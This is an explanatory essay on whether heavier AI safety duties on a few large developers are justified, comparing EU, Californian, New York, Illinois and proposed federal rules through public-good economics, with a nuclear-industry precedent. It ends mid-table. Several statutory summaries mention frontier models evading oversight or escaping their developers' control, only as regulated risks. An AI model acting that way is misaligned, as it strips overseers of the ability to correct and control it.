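# Are heavier safety obligations on a few large AI developers justified by the benefit everyone draws from safety?

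## Which developers carry the heavier duties, and what must they do?

A general-purpose AI model can write, program, answer questions and do many other jobs without separate training for each. Only a few companies build the most capable ones. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted safety rules for those companies, out of concern that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or could itself carry out a large cyberattack without human supervision. The rules apply to developers that used more than a set amount of computing to train a model, which excludes most AI firms. The three American states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

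Whether it is right to place these duties on a few firms when everyone shares in the benefit depends on who should do the safety work, who should pay for it, and who gains from it. These questions can have different answers, though people often confuse them. When a city maintains a bridge, engineers inspect it, taxpayers pay the engineers, and drivers benefit, including drivers from elsewhere who pay the city nothing. Under the AI laws, the large developers do most of the safety work and, at least at first, pay most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the firms.

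Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on two decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties to a model or its developer. The American laws set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, which would take a laptop performing a trillion operations a second about three million years. Whether compute picks out the right firms is a separate dispute. A frontier model is one above the threshold in the relevant law.

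In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it, such as the smoke that neighbours breathe from a household's wood stove. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for the rest, such as a street lamp. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to its cost, as when a resident uses the street lamp but leaves the neighbours to pay for it.

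### The laws side by side

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models and singles out those with what it calls systemic risk. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced its entire text through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026) compares the three state laws. The last row of the table shows the main federal bill, which Congress has not passed.

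| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Duties of every covered developer | Extra duties of the largest | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | None | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
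| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; no retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments; report regularly on risks from internal use; anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
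| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | As in California | Transparency report; report incidents within 72 hours | Framework, summaries and internal-use reports as in California; file a disclosure statement; pay a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in New York, plus protection for staff who raise safety concerns | As in New York, plus an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly independent audit | As in New York | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
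| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; then $5 billion and $10 billion | Transparency report; report incidents within 72 hours | Large: framework, yearly audit, registration, fee. Very large: continuous review by a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breach of an emergency order | Not law |

### Europe: one tier, and a presumption

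EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue then that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk. American state officials have no comparable discretion, because under the state laws the number of operations alone determines who is a frontier developer.

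A developer above the European line must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, spells out these broad duties, and its Safety and Security chapter is meant for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs up to the chapter writes a safety framework and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It then tests each model for four named dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the regulation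 and must show in another way that it meets them.

For the first year the Commission could not impose fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose the fines in the table. The European rules have no revenue threshold, so a start-up above 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as a company a thousand times its size. The maximum fine does depend on size. It is 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it grows with the firm once turnover passes 500 million euros.

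### The three states: what the lower tier owes

The state laws closely resemble one another because New York and Illinois both borrowed from California. All three target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The acts do not cover biased hiring tools or bad medical advice from a chatbot.

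Most companies that use AI also fall outside New York's act. Firms that only deploy, license or build on models developed by others are not frontier developers under it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research. For other developers, the count of computing operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

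A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has modest duties. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report. In New York, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most developers already publish this information in the documentation that accompanies a model, and that documentation satisfies the statute. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

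The statutes define such incidents narrowly. The New York and Illinois acts require developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the trained numerical parameters that make up the model) or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers need not report a theft under these categories if it has not yet hurt anyone, though the copied model might cause harm later and elsewhere.

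The duties that smaller frontier developers do have are weakly enforced. California's law, the New York act and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply their main civil penalties only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report or disclose an incident breaks the law but does not face these penalties.

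### The three states: what the top tier owes

A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if its annual gross revenue exceeds 500 million dollars. This includes revenue from any source, not only AI, and the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control.

The central extra duty is the frontier AI framework, a public document in which the developer describes how it handles catastrophic risk. New York requires it to cover ten topics, including the thresholds for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards applied when a model crosses them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise each model's risk assessments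 and their results. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

The legislators let each developer choose its own safety thresholds and safeguards, and the statute makes it a violation for a developer not to comply with its own framework. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little. Publication is supposed to make up for this weakness, since customers, journalists and rival firms can all read a thin framework. According to the New York bill's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers gave information consistent and sufficient enough to protect the public. For a firm that already writes a serious framework, the law therefore adds less new work than the list of duties suggests, but the firm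 can no longer quietly drop the practice.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The auditor checks whether the company published what the act requires and followed its own framework, but does not assess whether that framework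 is good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state (every two years in New York, every year in Illinois) and to cover the state's costs of running the law in pro rata shares. Neither act specifies how to calculate the shares. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the same office has to read their incident reports. The largest firms therefore fund the supervision of the whole group.

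Very few developers now meet either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold, but the number meeting the compute threshold may grow. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a projection of roughly 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. If that is close to right, the revenue threshold will be the main reason the heaviest duties still fall on only a few developers.

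### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December 2026, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would need to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will have the majority.

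The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold but largely changes how it classifies developers above that threshold. A developer counts as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test covers heavily funded laboratories with few customers so far, which the state laws would leave in the lower tier.

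Large developers would owe a framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration and a fee, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. Unlike the Illinois auditor, it would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The bill's standard is that precautions must be sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will act on the recommendations, and the verifier another seven to say whether that is enough.

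Some of the bill's powers apply to frontier developers of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, through a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. The penalty of up to a million dollars a day for reporting failures also applies to even the smallest frontier developer. The bill defines incidents more broadly than state laws do, since it counts theft of model weights whether or not anyone gets hurt. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), calls the framework risk-based but then describes requirements tiered by developer size. The bill contains some of both.

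A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The bill's stated aim for these adjustments is to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others. If small developers turned out to be more dangerous than expected, Congress would have to lower the thresholds to cover them.

The hardest fight is over state law. As introduced, section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause targeted. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that changes the clause to "floor preemption", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group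 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, but the full text had not come out by the end of that month. Under a floor, federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides which law is more protective.

A company with 600 million dollars of yearly revenue that has spent 900 million on AI over three years is a large frontier developer in all three states but would be an ordinary one under the federal bill. A laboratory with 100 million dollars of yearly revenue and 2 billion of AI spending over the same period would be an ordinary frontier developer in the states and a large one under the bill. Neither set of rules contains the other, so a court or an agency would have to compare them clause by clause, or perhaps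 firm by firm.

Anthropic, one of the developers that a federal law would bind, has drafted a bill, the AEGIS Act, which adds to the criticism that companies write such rules to suit themselves. More state bills may also come. Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 threshold and a top tier at 500 million dollars. It died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but its sponsor intends to bring it back.

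### One developer moves through the tiers

Suppose a company, Ashgrove, has trained a single model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The state laws count only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ashgrove took in $400 million in 2026 and has spent $350 million a year on AI development for three years. It sells access to its model in all three states and in the EU.

In Europe, Ashgrove is eleven times over the threshold and has the full set of duties, whatever its revenue. Its fines are capped at 15 million euros, because that is more than 3 percent of its turnover, which is 12 million dollars. In California, and from 1 January 2027 in New York and Illinois, it is a lower-tier frontier developer. It publishes a page or two about each new model. If a critical safety incident occurs, it has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or 24 hours to alert an authority if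 lives are in immediate danger. It doesn't have to have a framework, file a disclosure statement or pay a share of anyone's costs.

The FRONTIER Act would immediately put the same company in a higher tier, because its revenue over 36 months is far above 50 million dollars and its AI spending totals 1.05 billion. The company would have to adopt a framework, undergo an annual audit and pay a registration fee. It would still be far from having to retain a verifier, as very large developers must.

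If Ashgrove takes in 520 million dollars in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in all three states on 1 January 2028, because the state laws look at revenue in the preceding calendar year. It must then have a framework in place, and it may not operate its model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share. Its next transparency report must summarise its risk assessments, and it must begin making regular reports on internal use. Illinois gives it until 31 March before the audit duty starts, but neither the New York nor the Illinois act gives a newly large developer a similar grace period for the framework, so in practice Ashgrove has to write one in the autumn of 2027, before it knows whether it will need one. It also faces the states' main penalties for the first time. The maximum for a first violation is a million dollars, about 0.2 percent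 of its yearly revenue.

Ashgrove's duties jump on 1 January, although its model is no more dangerous than it was on 31 December. Such a jump is called a threshold cliff, and it can lead a firm to stay just below the line, for instance by pushing a few December contracts into the new year. Duties can also fall. If Ashgrove's revenue slips to 490 million dollars in 2028, it returns to the lower tier in 2029 and the states can no longer make it keep a framework. Because affiliates' revenue counts, Ashgrove could also have reached the top tier without growing. Had a supermarket chain with revenues of 30 billion dollars bought it in the spring of 2027, it would have become a large frontier developer when the sale closed.

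## In what sense is AI safety a public good, and who gains from it?

"Safety" can mean a model that works properly for the customer who pays for it, public trust in AI companies, knowledge of how to make models safe, or the absence of an AI catastrophe. Different people gain from each of these, and only some of them are public goods.

Economists sort goods by whether people can be excluded from them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and several other institutions, applies this scheme to AI. An oil reserve is a private good because its owner can fence it off and can burn the oil only once. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can shut out people who don't subscribe, but one more subscriber takes almost nothing from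 the others. Fish in the open ocean are a common good because nobody can keep the boats out and every catch leaves fewer fish. A stable climate is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others.

| Meaning of "safety" | Who gains | Can the provider keep others out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that works safely | Mostly its buyer and seller | Yes | Hardly |
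| Public trust in the industry | All AI developers | No | No, though one firm's accident can destroy it for all |
| Safety knowledge | Anyone able to apply it | Only until publication | No |
| Absence of a catastrophe | Everyone | No | No |

### Who gains from each kind

When a hospital buys a model to draft discharge letters, and the vendor has tested it to make sure it doesn't invent drug doses, the hospital and its patients benefit. The hospital pays, and a clinic that hasn't bought the product gets nothing. Because software can serve many customers at once, this kind of safety is closer to a club good than a private good, but the vendor can charge for it in either case. Buyers can't always judge how safe a product is, which is a reason for consumer protection law, but the American frontier statutes don't address such failures.

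Public trust is harder to charge for. If people believe that AI companies are careful, they buy more, and legislators feel less pressure to impose strict rules. A developer that did nothing to earn this trust benefits from it as much as one that spent heavily to do so. Trust is therefore a public good within the industry, but it is less clearly good for anyone else, since people who trust the companies too much may come to harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the industry. Most of that loss would fall on the developer's competitors, so each firm has a reason to take less care than would be best for the industry as a whole.

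Safety knowledge doesn't wear out with use. A developer that finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour can keep it secret, but can't take it back once it's published. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes AI safety as a public good that may be underfunded by default, and proposes an international research project that states would contribute to jointly. The project would publish its safety findings and could license its commercially valuable ones to member states. In practice, published findings directly benefit only those with a model to apply them to and the staff to do it.

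Developers may not use a safety method even when it is available to them, so a disaster could still happen despite a great deal of published safety research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt the best practices.

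The frontier statutes aim to prevent catastrophes, and the absence of a catastrophe fully meets both tests for a public good. If nobody uses a model to start an epidemic this year, a fisherman in Senegal who has never seen a chatbot benefits without taking anything from anyone else, and no developer could withhold that benefit from him. Like most of the people these state laws protect, he has no vote in California or New York and pays no tax there.

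### Where the Oxford and Carnegie paper hesitates

Blomquist and colleagues find public goods at three layers: the basic reliability of AI systems, along with shared testing tools; scientific understanding; and institutions, such as agreed procedures for responding to incidents. They leave open whether knowledge is the public good or only a tool for producing it, as medical knowledge is a tool for public health. Few people can apply the knowledge, and an engineer's time spent at one laboratory is unavailable to others.

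The paper sometimes treats a thing, such as a technical standard, as non-excludable because people can share it. That is a weaker property than non-excludability, since a company can share its test for dangerous capabilities or keep it secret, but nobody can stop others from benefiting when an epidemic is prevented. The paper does allow that the tools may be excludable even where the safety they produce is not. The strongest public-good argument for the laws on frontier models therefore concerns safety itself, and the case for any particular tool depends on how much it contributes to safety.

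The paper's most important reservation is about accountability. Leading developers and governments now seem to be the ones responsible for AI safety, so others have a clear moral argument for demanding that they act. That demand may weaken if everyone starts to describe safety as a shared global project. The paper suggests building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food, partly because this keeps it clear who must do what.

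Safety research can also make models more capable. Understanding a model's internal workings better may help people supervise it, but it may also help someone build a riskier system, so rival governments will hesitate to share such research. Some safety work, such as shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and tools that detect harmful content, is easy to separate from capability. Alignment research, which tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend, is much harder to separate. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which a company presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

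Poorer countries have their own reason for suspicion, because safety requirements could slow their access to the technology. Companies may also invest less in safety advances if they expect to bear the cost and then give them away. The paper endorses no policy and ends with a list of research questions.

### How separate efforts add up

Public goods differ in how the amount provided depends on each person's contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated this amount as the sum of all contributions, and he analysed two other rules.

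Contributions add up when three households spend 6, 3 and 1 hours clearing a shared path, which gets 10 hours of clearing. If three farms on a low island each build a stretch of the sea wall, at heights of 6, 3 and 1 metres, the whole island has 1 metre of protection because the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer calls this the weakest-link rule. His best-shot rule applies when, for example, three teams look for a drug and their candidates cure 6, 3 and 1 patients in every ten. Doctors will prescribe the best drug, so six patients in every ten are cured.

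| Rule | Result of efforts of 6, 3 and 1 | If the largest contributor adds 1 | If the smallest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot | 6 | 7 | 6 |

In the weakest-link case, where safety depends on the smallest contribution, extra work by the strongest contributor achieves nothing, and exempting a single contributor can undo what all the others have done. In the best-shot case, where safety depends only on the largest contribution, the weaker contributors could stop altogether without reducing it.

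The rules also change the temptation to free ride. Suppose that three firms can each take a precaution that costs 3 million dollars:

- Under the sum, each precaution is worth 2 million to every firm. The group gains 6 million for an outlay of 3, but the firm that pays loses a million, so no firm acts.
- Under the best shot, a single precaution is enough and is worth 4 million to every firm. A firm that acts ends up with 1 million, and a firm that leaves it to another ends up with 4.
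- Under the weakest link, each firm gains 4 million only if all three act. If the other two act, a firm does better by joining them, because it then nets 1 million instead of nothing. If it expects another firm to shirk, acting just costs it 3 million.

Hirshleifer therefore found that the weakest-link rule considerably reduces the undersupply of a public good and that the best-shot rule makes it worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with players moving in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. The turn-taking probably matters. Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that players who choose at the same time under the weakest-link rule could settle at many levels of effort, including zero, but reach the best of those levels when one can see what another has done. AI developers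 see little of each other's precautions, though published safety frameworks give them some information, so the experiments may make cooperation among developers look easier than it is.

In Varian's model, when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the law does best to fine whoever can reduce the risk at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to the losses that a failure causes everyone else. This doesn't work in general when safety depends on the weakest link, so the law has to set a standard of care and make any party that falls below it pay when the system fails. A law that puts its duties on a few firms therefore suits cases where safety depends on the sum or the best shot, but it suits the weakest-link case only if the firms it leaves out can do little damage.

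### Which rule fits which kind of safety

Product safety needs no rule for combining developers' efforts, since each buyer gets the result of its own vendor's work. For safety knowledge, Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the benefit of breakthroughs, such as a method of proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified, depends on the single best effort (the "best shot"). They suggest that the benefit of shared assessment standards depends on the sum of many contributions. Only the best-shot case gives a reason to concentrate the work in a few well-equipped laboratories, and the American state laws don't require large developers to do any research for others.

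Trust is close to a weakest-link good, because one notorious failure can damage firms that did nothing wrong. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same rule to preventing catastrophes. They argue that unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others, as a disease outbreak can, so every country needs basic monitoring. Whether the rule strictly holds depends on how the catastrophe comes about.

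Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose which one to use. Suppose that two developers block 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon and a third blocks half. The attacker will go to the third, so the other two developers' care does almost nothing to stop him. Safety then depends on the weakest link, provided that the third developer's model is capable enough to help. If it isn't, only the other two developers' safeguards matter.

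The total risk of an accident is more like the sum of the developers' individual risks. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. The chance that at least one of them does is about 3 percent. If two developers cut their risk to 0.1 percent and the law exempts the third, which stays at 1 percent, the total falls to about 1.2 percent. That is four times the 0.3 percent that would remain if all three had cut their risk, but less than half the original 3 percent.

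This matters for the state laws, because a developer in their lower tier does not have to adopt a safety framework, however capable its model. The heavy duties on its larger rivals still do a good deal to prevent accidents, but they may do very little to stop a determined attacker if the smaller firm has neglected its safeguards.

Each additional developer is another possible weak link. Varian shows that when participants differ in their costs, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as their number grows, since the worst of a larger group tends to be worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a similar problem among well-meaning parties, the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful step becomes more likely as more of them decide separately whether to take it. If ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a certain kind of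 model safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40 percent.

### When one firm's accident hurts them all

Before 1979, each American nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). That year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the companies came to see unsafe utilities as a threat to all of them. In December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants.

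The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it works in a chapter of its report, *Changing Business as Usual*. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that inspection only. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which means it must shut down. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and reads out the grades, and any executive whose plant got a 4 must account for it on the spot.

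Utilities also have a financial reason to satisfy INPO. They insure their plants through a company they own together, which charges lower premiums for sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have to worry about its cover. In the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found workers asleep on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down, INPO harshly criticised the company's management and its plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs.

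INPO's safety work benefits both its members and the public. It posts lessons from inspections on a private portal, with the plant's name removed, so these lessons are a club good. Members use them to protect public confidence in nuclear power, which no plant can keep to itself. People living near the reactors gain from fewer accidents, but they never see the grades INPO gives plants. Members share the cost according to how many reactors each owns, and INPO's budget for 2010 was 99 million dollars. It now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

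INPO's record looks good. The oil spill commission credits it with part of the industry's improvement since the 1980s, including far fewer emergency shutdowns. But federal inspectors visited the same plants throughout, so INPO's share is hard to measure. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can be impartial. The commission regarded such bodies as a supplement to government regulation and warned against using them as a substitute.

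Membership is voluntary, and some newcomers have held back. In April, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. But the reactor developer TerraPower became an operating member in July, according to a forum post, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Marlin, 2026). Still, the established utilities have a good deal to lose from a start-up that they can't inspect.

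AI developers are exposed to each other in much the same way, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the accident they should fear an "AI Three Mile Island." Copying INPO would be harder for them because an inspector from a rival firm would see the technology they compete on, whereas American nuclear plants use a small number of known designs. The oil spill commission noted the same worry about trade secrets in offshore drilling. Whether AI developers would set up anything comparable without legal pressure is a separate question.

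### Supplying a good or refraining from harm

The discussion so far treats safety as something that developers produce and other people enjoy. A serious objection is that developers already owe people this safety. Suppose a quarry company covers its explosive charges before blasting so that no rock lands on the village below. The villagers benefit, the company can't exclude any of them, and one villager's safety doesn't reduce another's. By the economists' tests, the company has supplied a public good. Yet hardly anyone would thank it for a public service or call the villagers free riders, because it already had a duty not to hit them with rocks. On this view, a developer that keeps its model from helping to start an epidemic has likewise done only what it owed.

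The economists' tests can't settle the matter because they cover who benefits but not what anyone had a right to expect beforehand. A village is equally safe from falling rocks whether the company that prevents them is doing it a favour or meeting an obligation. Likewise, the fine in Varian's model makes the responsible party take the right amount of care, and the calculation comes out the same whether or not that party was doing wrong before.

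Blomquist and colleagues raise a worry about accountability that is close to the objection. They also cite critics of climate agreements who complain that describing a problem in terms of global public goods can make all countries equally responsible for it, even when some did much more than others to create it.

If the objection is right, the puzzle about a few firms working for everyone's benefit mostly goes away. The duty depends on who creates the danger and how much, rather than on how many people benefit. The quarry would have to cover its blasting charges even if there were only one cottage below. This counts against the large developers' complaint that they do the work while others enjoy the result. It also counts against exempting smaller developers, because a small quarry isn't allowed to throw rocks at people either. A legislature could still ask a small firm for less paperwork,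 but it would need a better reason than size to let the firm take less care with an equally dangerous model.

The objection has limits, though. Nobody has a duty to create no risk at all, or driving would be forbidden. The duty is to take reasonable care, and how much care is reasonable depends partly on what it costs and how many people it protects, so the benefit to others still helps determine how much a developer must do. Misuse complicates the duty further, because when a terrorist uses a model, the developer hasn't attacked anyone. Its position is more like that of a pharmacist who sells a poison without checking the prescription. Most people would say the pharmacist must check, but they may disagree about how far he must go to stop a customer who lies to him.

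Some of the legal duties also go beyond a firm's own risks. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities and protecting its weights from theft are ways of not endangering people. Publishing a new test that competitors can use is much closer to supplying a public good, and so is paying for a regulator that supervises other firms, as New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to do. Large developers can complain that duties like these make them do more than control their own risks, a complaint the quarry company doesn't have.

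## Would the largest developers do enough without being obliged to?

A large developer has its own reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe. A disaster could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and lead governments to shut its products down, and its owners and staff would be among the people at risk. If those reasons are strong enough, a safety law only makes the developer document what it does anyway, but otherwise the public's safety depends on the law.

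### When one member pays for everyone

The economist Mancur Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) restates an argument he first made in 1965, using the case of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer is tempted to free ride, since his dues to the association that lobbies for the tariff are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. Each member's share of the benefit from its own contribution shrinks as a group grows, from a tenth among ten equal members to a millionth among a million. Large groups therefore seldom act in their common interest unless something rewards the people who contribute or punishes those who don't. Olson called these rewards and punishments selective incentives, and his examples include the journals and insurance that doctors' associations offer only to members.

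Small groups can do better, because at least one member may gain so much from the shared good that it would rather pay the whole cost than go without. Olson called such a group "privileged". Suppose a hotel and three guesthouses share a mountain road. Clearing the snow costs $1,000 a week, and a week with the road closed would cost the hotel $5,000 in bookings and each guesthouse $200. The hotel will clear the road even if nobody helps. The guesthouses then have no reason to contribute, so the hotel pays the entire bill for a road they all use. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

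The hotel can't easily bargain its way out. It could threaten to leave the snow, but nobody would believe the threat, because the hotel would lose 25 times as much as any guesthouse.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) looks for this pattern in NATO, whose members all benefit when the alliance deters an attack. It ranks 14 members by the size of their economies in 1964 and by the share of national product that each spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9 percent, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two lists match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. It hardly changed after allowing for income per person.

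Their more telling evidence comes from supply depots, pipelines and other shared facilities, whose costs the members split by negotiated, fixed percentages. Here the correlation was −0.54, so smaller countries tended to pay a larger share of their income than larger ones. By the paper's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63 percent of the members' combined national income and paid 74 percent of their military spending, but only 37 percent of the cost of the shared facilities. If American generosity had explained the military figure, the United States should have paid a disproportionately large share of the facilities too.

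The evidence has weak points. It covers only fourteen countries, and the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave the smaller members their own reason to pay. European governments have also answered American complaints by saying that much American military spending has nothing to do with Europe. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for spending that serves a country's private purposes, and give Portugal's war against the independence movement in Angola as an example. Portugal spent 7.7 percent despite having the second-smallest economy on the list. They found that private benefits like this reduce both the shortfall in the shared good and the unevenness of the burden. They also refused to draw a moral from the results, since a model of who will pay doesn't show who ought to.

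AI developers resemble the NATO allies in some respects. A few of them are much larger than the rest, and a large developer has more to lose if an accident leads a government to ban a whole class of products. Developers also benefit privately from safety work, for example when it leads customers to trust their products. But NATO's members received most of the benefit of their alliance, whereas most people who would gain from preventing an AI catastrophe don't develop AI.

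### A measure that costs 20 and yields 100

Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and prevents, on average, $100 million of harm, of which $10 million would have fallen on large developers, $2 million on small developers, and $88 million on the general public. The measure would bring a net gain of $80 million, but the large developers will decline to fund it because they would pay $20 million to save $10 million. The small developers have even less reason to pay.

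The table keeps the total benefit at 100 and changes only how much of it goes to the large developers.

| Gain to large developers | Gain to everyone else | Large developers' balance after paying 20 | Would they pay unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | −15 | No |
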